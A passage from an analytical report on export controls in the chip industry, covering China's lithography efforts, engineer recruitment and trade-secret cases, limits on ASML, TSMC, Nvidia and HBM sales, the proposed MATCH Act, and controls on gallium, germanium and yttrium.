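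In August 2026 the prototype had still made no chips (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, has since confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture 2026, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it says uses 90 percent Chinese components. The source produces 15 watts, and mass production is three to five years away (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). A light source is only one part of a scanner, and this one is far too weak for commercial use. The experts interviewed by Jo (2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*) doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said he had yet to hear of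 a previously announced Chinese DUV machine in mass production.

Chinese DUV machines have come further. In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that China had started producing its own immersion DUV tools. The planned output is about five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese model uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, the project has copied much of what ASML does but still depends on Zeiss for lenses.

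The forecasts differ partly because they refer to different milestones. The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, estimate that chipmakers will use such machines on a large commercial scale in the late 2030s. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and saw commercial chips from its machines in 2019. At the same pace, the Shenzhen project would produce commercial chips in 2043. It will probably be quicker, because its engineers know that the design works and can study it, but it still needs the optics and years of testing with chipmakers.

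### What ASML and its partners learn from one another

ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. ASML tells suppliers such as Zeiss what it needs and develops parts with them, but it doesn't have to learn to polish the mirrors itself. The Shenzhen prototype fits this division of labour. Former ASML employees could help assemble a working system, but they could not supply skills that only Zeiss has.

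Chipmakers contribute another kind of knowledge. Low and colleagues stress that bringing a scanner into mass production takes long cooperation between the toolmaker and its customers. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, thirteen years before commercial production with EUV began. During such a period, the chipmaker learns which resists, masks and settings work, and ASML learns which parts fail and what limits output. ASML's field engineers, who install and maintain machines in customers' factories, are well placed to see both.

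ASML's engineers can use what they learn in one factory at the next, so the company probably spreads knowledge of how to run scanners. It guards knowledge of how to build them much more closely, and even inside the company only selected employees can see EUV information. A Chinese foundry that receives ASML's engineers learns to keep its DUV machines productive, and a proposed ban on servicing scanners would make that harder. The people building the Shenzhen prototype needed knowledge that ASML does not pass to customers, and they got it by hiring people who had it.

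The best-connected supplier may therefore be a hub for one kind of knowledge but fairly closed about another. Supply maps show where its customers are, which is a guide to where the first kind goes. For the second, it would be more useful to know where its former employees now work.

### What limits on people have achieved

In response to the US rule of October 2022, American toolmakers almost immediately withdrew engineers from some Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The effect on the factories' output is hard to determine because BIS restricted advanced tools in the same package, so a fall in yield or production could come from missing engineers, missing machines or both. Comparing plants that lost only their service staff with plants that lost neither staff nor tools would show the effect of losing engineers more clearly.

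The rule would also not have covered most of the people in these cases, because it applies to US persons. The CXMT defendants came from Korean companies, and the EUV project recruited Chinese-born staff from a Dutch one. Much of the recruitment also came before the rule. CXMT's plan dates from 2016, Liang moved to SMIC in 2017, and the wider Chinese recruitment drive began in 2019.

Other governments have relied largely on trade-secret law, which tends to take effect late. By the time a Korean court sentenced Kim in February 2025, CXMT had been making 10-nanometre-class DRAM for more than a year. Kim was fined 200 million won (about $139,000), roughly a third of the smallest signing bonus in the Chinese recruitment drive. The prison term is a stronger deterrent, but only for people who expect to be within reach of the Korean authorities. In 2019 ASML won $845 million from a former engineer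 it had accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and went on working in Beijing with government support.

Limits on hiring can act sooner. A Korean court has barred two former Samsung flash-memory designers from working for SK Hynix until 30 April 2027 (Wang, 2026, *South Korean court bars former Samsung NAND designers*). By then some of what they know will be out of date. Both companies are Korean and must obey the court, but a Chinese employer need not. The Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked the company's image-sensor secrets to China while seeking work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*).

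The Netherlands is preparing rules that would require research institutions to screen staff for access to sensitive technology. The rules are too new to have a measurable effect, and they will not cover engineers who have already retired. European privacy law also limits how far ASML can track its former employees.

### Know-how without a trade link

Import-weighted studies assume that a country learns from those it buys from. In the EUV case, this assumption fails for the machine itself, since China imported none. In the DRAM case, the method would correctly identify Korea as a source of knowledge because China buys many Korean chips, but the knowledge came from engineers who had left a Korean competitor. Countries with large chip industries tend both to export chips and to employ people worth hiring, so trade and flows of know-how can be correlated even if neither causes the other.

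Supply links still matter because suppliers can carry secrets between competitors, as in the SK Hynix case, and because imported machines make the knowledge usable. Even with Liang, SMIC could not have made seven-nanometre chips without foreign equipment.

These cases are a poor guide to how often such transfers work. Most became well known because the recipient succeeded or because someone took the engineers to court. Failed transfers rarely lead to lawsuits, and engineers who pass on skills quietly and legally leave few records. Hongxin is one of the few well-documented failures, and it ran out of money before anyone could test its know-how. To estimate how much know-how a typical move transfers, researchers would need the career records of everyone who left companies such as Samsung and ASML, matched with the later yields of the factories they joined.

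## Controls on the most connected suppliers: TSMC, ASML, Nvidia and memory makers

A control on a supplier can affect its customers in three ways. They may lose goods, such as chips or machines. They may learn less from the supplier, because its engineers stop visiting and it stops sending technical files. They also gain a reason to build a replacement, which works against the policy. In the delay rule, customers feel the loss of goods once their stockpile cover K runs out, while the incentive to replace the supplier shortens the substitution time T.

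Since 2019 governments have limited what TSMC, ASML, Nvidia and the makers of high-bandwidth memory may sell to China, so one can compare what Chinese companies could buy and make before and after each control. These comparisons are rough because, during the same years, China spent heavily on its chip industry, a worldwide chip shortage came and went, and demand for AI chips rose sharply.

### Huawei without TSMC

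Until 2020 TSMC made Huawei's most advanced processors. In May of that year BIS ruled that any foundry using American equipment needed a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. The rule allowed 120 days to finish wafers already in production, and TSMC made its last shipments in mid-September.

Huawei spent those months stocking up. The phones it released that autumn had a five-nanometre processor from TSMC, as advanced as Apple's. Its next advanced phone processor did not appear until August 2023. SMIC made it on a seven-nanometre process, a generation that TSMC had started producing in 2018, according to Low and colleagues. Losing access to TSMC's chips took Huawei from level with the best phone makers to about five years behind TSMC's schedule.

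The cut-off also failed to keep all TSMC-made dies from Huawei. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. The dies had reportedly reached Huawei through orders from another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's accelerator sales after 2020 are therefore a poor measure of what SMIC could make.

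Direct estimates of SMIC's output are uncertain too. According to a summary of the CSIS report copied into the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, SMIC has a capacity of 20,000 seven-nanometre wafers a month and a yield of around 20 percent. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's accelerators had reached nearly 40 percent. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

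These estimates are hard to reconcile. About 80 Ascend dies of roughly 650 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so a 20 percent yield gives 16 good dies per wafer. Huawei's 910C accelerator uses two dies, so 200,000 of them need 400,000 good dies, or 25,000 wafers. SMIC could process that many in about five weeks. Unless phone chips took most of the capacity, or memory or packaging limited output, at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

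This episode provides little evidence about learning, because Huawei lost TSMC's design kits but TSMC had never taught it to run a factory. Huawei had a strong incentive to build a replacement for TSMC, and acted on it mostly by buying from other central suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* estimated that the network of factories around Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would have made the network the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

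### The scanners ASML never delivered

*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that ASML's EUV scanners cost $150 million to $400 million each and that the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. China had no stock of the scanners and could not buy them from anyone else. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls the policy "remarkably successful". Low and colleagues add that China cannot effectively make chips below seven nanometres without EUV, while TSMC now produces them at two nanometres.

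It is unclear how far SMIC would have advanced with EUV machines, because there is no comparison group. Intel and Samsung both have them and still fell behind TSMC, so part of the gap between SMIC and TSMC would probably exist anyway. Without the machines, Chinese engineers also missed years of running EUV scanners alongside ASML's staff, and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from that lost experience and how much from lacking the machines themselves.

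The incentive effect is easier to see, since the refusal led to the prototype in Shenzhen. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that others ridiculed the idea. One machine could help the people copying it, but it would not be enough for a commercial factory.

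### The scanners ASML did deliver

By contrast, governments restricted immersion DUV scanners late, in stages and with plenty of warning. From September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its better models, the NXT:2000i and newer. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that Chinese buyers were rushing to order before that date. Their purchases were large enough to show up in Dutch trade figures, according to the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*. A year later the Netherlands added a licence requirement for the older NXT:1980i.

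In November 2026 an anonymous lithography engineer estimated in *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) that about 350 advanced ASML scanners were operating in China. According to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), a September count by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS) found that Chinese chipmakers had received about 343 immersion scanners since 2012, including 270 of the NXT:1980i, 22 of the NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i. The CTS figure is for deliveries, and it is unclear how many of the better machines still run, so the estimate of 350 in operation is probably a little high.

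CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion. By that estimate, two-thirds of the NXT:1980i scanners in China arrived in those two years. ASML's accounts are not detailed enough to confirm these numbers, but the 2024 figure can be partly checked. A US House committee found that 70 percent of ASML's advanced immersion systems went to China in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022, according to the defence news site SpaceWar. James puts ASML's output at about 130 such machines a year, and 70 percent of 130 is 91, close to the CTS estimate.

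If the estimates are right, the licence requirement of September 2024 had no visible effect on the number of NXT:1980i machines that China bought the following year. The Dutch government can still approve individual deliveries, and it evidently approved many. The earlier rule on better models seems to have worked, since the count includes only 28 of them.

The older model, the NXT:1980i, matters because chipmakers can use it to print features well below the 38 nanometres it resolves in a single exposure. To do this, a fab exposes the same layer several times with shifted patterns, a technique called multipatterning. The exposures have to line up almost perfectly, and this machine can align them to within 2.5 nanometres.

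If a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 70 percent of the time, and a seven-nanometre wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, one scanner can handle roughly 2,500 wafers a month, and eight can handle SMIC's 20,000. The other scanners in China make older chips and memory, and a fab would need etching tools, trained staff and better yields before it could convert them to seven-nanometre production. But if Chinese firms could convert them, a ban on new scanners would take years to limit seven-nanometre output. The delay rule leads to the same conclusion, since K is very large for a machine that lasts fifteen years or more.

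CTS raises concerns about this conversion. Buyers ordered many of the machines for less demanding work, and export licences often depend on what a buyer says it will make.

### China's own immersion scanners

China's replacement for these machines has only just reached fabs. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023, has delivered its first five immersion systems, which are now being validated there. James reports a plan for about 20 machines in 2027. At that rate, the company would need more than seventeen years to match the 343 scanners that foreign firms have delivered.

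These first machines are for 28-nanometre chips. In *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, James (2026) estimates that the first viable Chinese scanner for seven-nanometre chips will arrive in 2038. Chinese firms have done better with other kinds of equipment, but an executive at a supplier told Nikkei that lithography was "still a blank spot" (*Can China build its own ASML?*).

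It is hard to say how much of this effort comes from the controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that China named lithography a strategic technology in its 2006 national science plan, long before the first restriction. After the controls tightened, the country's third state chip fund made chipmaking equipment a priority. The controls probably sped up and enlarged an existing project, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate their effect.

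### Nvidia's chips, on and off

The rules on Nvidia's chips have both tightened and loosened, which makes them the most useful episode for studying incentives. The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS changed the criteria to total processing performance and processing performance per unit of area, which covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a total processing performance of about 2,400, compared with 15,800 for the H200.

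| From | Best Nvidia data-centre chip that a Chinese company could import legally | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | No special limits |
| October 2022 | A800, then H800 | Slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | H20 | Limits on processing power |
| April 2025 | None without a licence | BIS extends licensing to the H20 |
| July 2025 | H20 | Washington says it will grant licences |
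| January 2026 | H200 | Case-by-case review |

The best chip on the legal market in January 2026 was thus more than six times as powerful as the best one a month earlier. A study that treats everything after October 2022 as a single period of controls would average over very different rules.

Export controls on accelerators obviously reduce China's supply, but the fall in legal sales overstates the loss. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) mentions new evidence in November 2026 of large-scale smuggling to China through Singapore, and renting chips abroad remained legal until that month's rule on remote access. The controls cause little loss of learning, because buyers of accelerators learn how to use them and write software for them, but not how to make them.

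The H20 gives a rare view of the incentive effect, because Washington blocked its sale to China and then allowed it again. In August 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security risks. If the controls had only cut off supply, sales should have recovered. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced accelerators had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang was arguing for looser rules and had reason to make the damage sound permanent. But Beijing's reluctance to let the chip back in, even though Chinese companies wanted it, suggests that the controls had changed what the Chinese government would accept.

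The Nvidia rules gave Chinese firms an incentive to replace Nvidia's chips, but separate controls limit the supply of both the logic dies and the HBM that a Chinese accelerator needs. The incentive would have had much more effect if Huawei could still have used TSMC openly.

In December 2026 Congress moved to make part of the policy law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. The H200 would presumably stay available under case-by-case review. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the same package would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, make companies track their chips to combat smuggling, and require licences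 for remote access.

### Memory and the stockpile

In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of HBM to China. The rule covers stacks above a set bandwidth per square millimetre, a threshold that every type then in mass production exceeded. It applies to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make practically all of the world's HBM, so no supplier comparable to Nikon in lithography remains outside it.

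Chinese buyers anticipated the rule. The CSIS summary in the *Chinese semiconductor thread II* suggests that Huawei bought much of its HBM stockpile from Samsung before the rule took effect, possibly through shell companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that China had built up about 13 million HBM stacks. Huawei's 910C accelerator uses eight, so that would supply about 1.6 million accelerators. The stockpile would last eight years at Kessler's figure of 200,000 accelerators a year, or two years at 800,000. When the rule begins to limit Chinese output therefore depends on the production rate, and outside estimates of that rate differ widely.

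BIS controls the HBM inside a finished accelerator through the rules on the processor, so each H200 it allows into China brings six stacks with it. A Chinese company would find it difficult to remove and reuse them, but each H200 it buys reduces the number of Chinese accelerators it needs.

The worldwide memory shortage also makes it hard to tell how much of Chinese designers' shortfall the rule caused, since they would probably have struggled to buy enough memory in 2026 even without the rule.

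The HBM case shows more about incentives than about learning. Korean memory makers did not teach their Chinese customers how to make HBM, and the know-how that reached CXMT came through former employees, mostly before the export control. CXMT now has Huawei as a customer with few alternatives. In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 accelerators. The real figure may be quite different, since moving from standard DRAM to stacked memory is difficult. If the forecast is roughly right, the ban on foreign HBM will still have held Chinese accelerator output well below what the stockpile allowed while it lasted.

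### Comparisons between firms

Economists estimate the effect of an export control by comparing affected firms with similar unaffected firms over time, because a before-and-after comparison of the affected firms alone would also include the effects of everything else that happened in the same year.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines how export controls affected American suppliers. Once the U.S. government had restricted one of their Chinese customers, suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some the government had not targeted. The study found no sign that they replaced the lost business with partners at home or in friendly countries. The affected suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in stock-market value, and their bank loans, profits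 and employment fell.

The most important finding here is that suppliers dropped unrestricted customers, which means controls cut more links than the law requires. Chinese companies may therefore lose more goods than a list of banned items would suggest, and more learning too, since patent citations tend to follow supply links. The New York study did not measure learning, though, and it covers American suppliers in many industries rather than the central chip firms. Its estimates can't be applied directly to ASML or TSMC, which are much harder for a Chinese customer to replace.

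A clean comparison is harder to find among Chinese firms, because listed and unlisted firms often work together. SemiAnalysis describes two neighbouring factory buildings joined by a wafer bridge. One is on the Entity List and works on advanced logic, while the other imports tools freely because it officially makes only older chips. A researcher who compared the second building with the first would find that the listing had little effect, since the tools could serve both.

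The House Select Committee on the CCP investigated ASML's sales and reached a similar conclusion in *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Restrictions on particular companies had some effect on what they could obtain, but Chinese firms got around them by hiding who the real buyer was. SpaceWar reports that five Chinese companies Washington had restricted over military ties were still among the 30 biggest customers of each of the five leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024.

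Patent counts for restricted firms are also hard to interpret. A company that loses a supplier may file more patents because it has to invent its own version of something it used to buy, even while its chips get worse or more expensive. It may also cite fewer foreign patents, either because it has lost contact with foreign partners or because its field has moved to China, as Chen and Esposito's data suggest. To separate these effects, a study would have to compare restricted firms' patents in the field of the missing input with the firms' yields and products.

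National export totals are even less useful. From January to August 2026, China exported integrated circuits worth $256.75 billion, 103.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to customs data reported in the state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The average price per chip rose by 95.8 percent, so the number of chips grew by only about 4 percent. The exports also include chips from Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China.

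### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would close the gap in the rules on immersion scanners. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls with Washington's, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they did not, the Commerce Department would impose restrictions itself. According to @lithos_graphein's summary, the Senate's version would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China and end the servicing of existing ones. Servicing means repairs, software updates and training, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026).

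ASML is currently allowed to keep its older DUV machines in China running but not to upgrade them much, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Cutting off service would be the first large test of a know-how restriction on ASML. It would shrink K, because the machines would break down without parts and repairs, and it would end the regular visits in which engineers share what they have learned in other factories.

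Until the autumn of 2026, the bill seemed unlikely to pass. Support then grew after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the MATCH Act.

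That version is weaker than the original. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. His description does not make clear how much of the servicing ban survived. The House could vote on the bill within days, but Senator Ruben Gallego had said the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

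The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding the limits on ASML's exports. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands opposed the bill's reach beyond American territory and was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Reuters reporting in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026). Sjoerdsma also pointed out that the United States still sells China advanced AI chips while asking its allies to sell fewer machines. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", as quoted in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

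Both governments have financial interests at stake as well as principles. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Reiners adds that China might retaliate against the Netherlands, and that the White House could decline to enforce the bill's toughest parts even if it passes. The law might then provoke retaliation without preventing many machine sales.

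### Would a ban speed up Chinese scanners?

ASML argues that the MATCH Act would defeat its own purpose by speeding up China's development of competing machines. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said this in October 2026, as Zhang reports, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said much the same a month later. ASML would lose a lot of business under the act, but its argument may still be right. Analysts in Liu (2026), *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, also thought that ASML's dominance was safe unless the United States stepped in.

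Supporters of the bill answer that replacements take too long to matter. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that China would probably be unable to make its own chips "for years to come" without these tools. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) reports that the CTS analysis found a gap of 14 years between Chinese prototypes and series production, which supports the general point.

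Both sides can be right, because one is talking about how T changes and the other about how long it is. Suppose Chinese scanners for seven-nanometre chips would arrive in 2038 if ASML kept selling and servicing its machines, and in 2034 if a ban in 2027 gave Chinese toolmakers every domestic order. Suppose also that ASML's machines would run for only two years without its help. The ban would stop advanced production from 2029 to 2034, but China would no longer need ASML from 2034, four years earlier than otherwise. A government would accept that exchange if it expected the most important years for AI to come before 2034, but might refuse it if it expected them later.

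The result depends heavily on how long the machines last without ASML. If Chinese engineers could keep them running until 2034 with salvaged and copied parts, the ban would deprive China of new machines but barely reduce its existing output, and China's dependence on ASML would still end early.

@lithos_graphein, who writes as an engineer with 30 years in lithography, thinks the danger is greater than ASML suggests. While ASML services its machines, it controls their parts and much of the data they produce, some of which the fabs can't see. The ban would end learning from ASML's engineers, but once they left, Chinese toolmakers could take the machines apart and use the data to improve their own designs. @lithos_graphein also argues that continued sales keep Chinese toolmakers out of the market, because even Nikon, with scanners as good as ASML's, cannot get into advanced fabs.

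The argument about data is plausible but hard to check from outside. The argument about the market is weaker, since Chinese fabs are already testing Aishengna's scanners while ASML continues to sell. Reverse engineering has also been under way for years without a servicing ban, and a Chinese toolmaker would still have to learn to make the lenses even if it had every ASML scanner in the country.

Fedasiuk and Torres propose controls based on what a tool can do rather than the buyer's stated use, a presumption of denial for all of China, and limits on servicing. A countrywide rule would address the shell companies and the neighbouring buildings, but not stockpiling before the rule takes effect. At the rate CTS estimates for 2025, about 37 more scanners could reach China during the 150 days that the MATCH Act gives allies.

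## Controls on small and specialised suppliers: materials, components and design software

TSMC, ASML and Nvidia are among the best-connected firms in the chip industry, so controls on them cannot show whether cutting off a less connected supplier would have as large an effect. Governments have also restricted acids, minor metals, design software and transistors that cost a few cents each. Buyers spent little on each of these inputs compared with the value of what they made with it. Akimitsu's point about cost shares therefore applies to all of them, and the main danger is losing the input rather than paying more for it.

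### Three chemicals for Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for every shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. Until then, one bulk licence had covered many shipments. The chemicals were photoresist; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes mainly into phone screens. Japan cited weak Korean checks on re-exports, but the two countries were also in a dispute over Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour.

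Korea bought $144 million of the three chemicals from Japan in the first five months of 2019, according to The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan’s wartime history*. That rate, roughly $350 million a year, is about 0.3 percent of Korea's 2018 chip exports, which Wccftech's *Semiconductor Raw Material Import Critical For South Korean Industry* puts at $127 billion.

Estimates of Korea's dependence on Japan vary most for fluorinated polyimide. Korean industry data put Japan's share of imports at 94 percent, while Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, gives 45 percent and Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, give 21 percent. The two studies used different customs categories, both of which mix the specialised material with ordinary plastics. Estimates for the other two chemicals are closer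 together, at 32 to 44 percent for hydrogen fluoride and 88 to 94 percent for photoresist.

Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of each chemical to Korea with its exports to other countries and its exports of similar products. Hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea fell by 96.8 percent in the first quarter of the controls. Exports of the other two chemicals showed no clear change, partly because the rules covered only a small part of those two product categories. EUV photoresist, for instance, made up less than 1 percent of its category by weight.

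According to Kim, Japan never used its power to block shipments, and Korean buyers were reacting to paperwork and the fear of a ban. Imports of Japanese photoresist nearly doubled in July 2019 as buyers stockpiled it, then fell by two-thirds, and were back to normal after a year. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80 percent at once and stayed down. Kim attributes the difference to Japan's initial share of supply. Korean buyers got 94 percent of their photoresist from Japan and could not easily switch, so they built up stocks, while they got 43 percent of their hydrogen fluoride there and already had other suppliers. The explanation fits the data, but it rests on three chemicals, and Kim inferred the fear of a ban from the number of news articles about the dispute.

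Photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold in value, mostly because the price per kilogram jumped, which is consistent with Korean firms having started to buy EUV resist there. Makioka and Zhang, who describe the Belgian supplier as a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the Belgian research centre imec, count this as successful substitution. Kim disagrees, because the supplier belonged to JSR and Japan's exports to Belgium rose at the same time. Samsung obtained six to ten months' worth of resist this way. Kim's reading seems right. Korea had found a second route to a Japanese supplier, so we cannot use the episode to estimate how long it would take to replace Japanese EUV resist.

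Korea replaced much of the hydrogen fluoride it bought from Japan. Monthly imports from Japan fell from $5.29 million to $680,000 within a year as Korean firms such as Soulbrain took over, according to Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game*. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) finds that Korean firms able to make the restricted materials expanded their plants and sold more but did not increase their research spending, which suggests that they already had most of the know-how. Makioka and Zhang add in the journal version of their study that Japanese companies' Korean subsidiaries also raised production, so the control pushed some Japanese production into the country it targeted.

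It is hard to tell whether the controls reduced chip output, because Korea's chip exports dropped in late 2019 but so did worldwide demand for memory. Makioka and Zhang also estimate that Korean imports of Dutch chipmaking equipment fell by 98.6 percent in the third quarter of 2019, and suggest that chipmakers paused their orders because they feared running out of chemicals. This is weak evidence, because scanners are so expensive that a few missing deliveries can sharply reduce a quarter's imports, and the slump in memory gave chipmakers another reason to wait. Japan relaxed the photoresist rule in December 2019 and lifted the controls in June 2023.

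### Gallium and germanium

China has required licences for gallium and germanium since 2023. It has suspended its later ban on sales to the United States, according to the state news agency Xinhua, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the part covering American military users still applies. Gallium now costs about 12 times as much outside China as inside, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha. At the 0.01 percent cost share assumed earlier, this price difference would add only 0.11 percent to the cost of a chip.

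A shortage of germanium is reportedly making it hard for Korean toolmakers to build lasers on time. In January 2026 China tightened its limits on dual-use exports to Japan, after Japan suggested that it might intervene militarily in a conflict over Taiwan. Japanese firms make many of the germanium lenses used in carbon dioxide lasers, which cut wafers, drill holes in chip substrates and drive the light source in EUV scanners. A Korean laser-industry source cited in *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (권, 2026), a report for the Korean newspaper ETNews, says that a Japanese lens maker had about a year's stock of germanium at the start of 2026 and almost none by December. Waiting times for the optics used to be about a year at most, but have reportedly reached three to four years.

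The stock delayed the damage by about a year. The shortage has not yet affected chip output, as far as anyone has reported. EUV scanners may be safer than the list of uses suggests, because ASML buys its lasers from the German company Trumpf.

Buyers' stocks and the Japanese dispute mattered more than supply concentration in determining which material first ran seriously short. China supplies 99 percent of the world's gallium and 68.6 percent of its germanium, which gives concentration scores of at least 9,804 and 4,700. Those scores alone would have suggested that gallium would run short first.

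The metals are not rare, and the obstacle to producing them outside China is investment. Akimitsu points out that Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the usual source of gallium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped production when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. Anyone who builds a new plant today risks China reopening supply and undercutting it. China has suspended its ban on exports to the United States for a year and then for two more months. This adds to the risk, because American buyers can get enough metal to put off signing long contracts with other suppliers.

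### Yttrium

Since April 2025 China has also required export licences for seven of the rare earths, a group of chemically similar metals. In October 2025 it added more rare earths and extended its rules to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much like the American foreign direct product rule. China has suspended the October measures until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April rules remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

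Of the seven, yttrium matters most for chips. Etching tools use a plasma that also erodes the inside of the tool, and the particles that come off can ruin wafers, so toolmakers coat the parts with yttrium oxide. China's exports of the oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, according to 王. Japan bought more from other countries, but its total imports still fell by about 70 percent, to 294 tonnes. That quantity would have cost $2.7 million at the Chinese price of $9,144 a tonne and $338 million at the European price of about $1.15 million a tonne. Japanese industry could afford even the European price, but the oxide was often not for sale.

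Accounts of how much stock Japan has left conflict. According to Наумова (2026), in *FT*, the Financial Times reported in October that the country had only a few months' supply. Japan's economy minister denied it, and the government keeps its reserves secret. So far the coating makers have been hurt, and two in North America told Reuters in February that they had paused some production. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia says its output is unaffected, though 吳 (2026), in *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*, reports that it worries about a long dispute.

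Replacing Chinese yttrium will take until 2027 or 2028. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028, and the French firm Solvay expects Brazilian raw material from the same year. USA Rare Earth delivered its first batch from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026. Separation is harder to replace than mining, because China has about 99 percent of the world's capacity for separating the heavier rare earths, including yttrium, and decades of experience. Its October 2025 rules also cover some of the processing technology. China therefore controls both the material and the know-how for producing it, although none of that know-how concerns chips.

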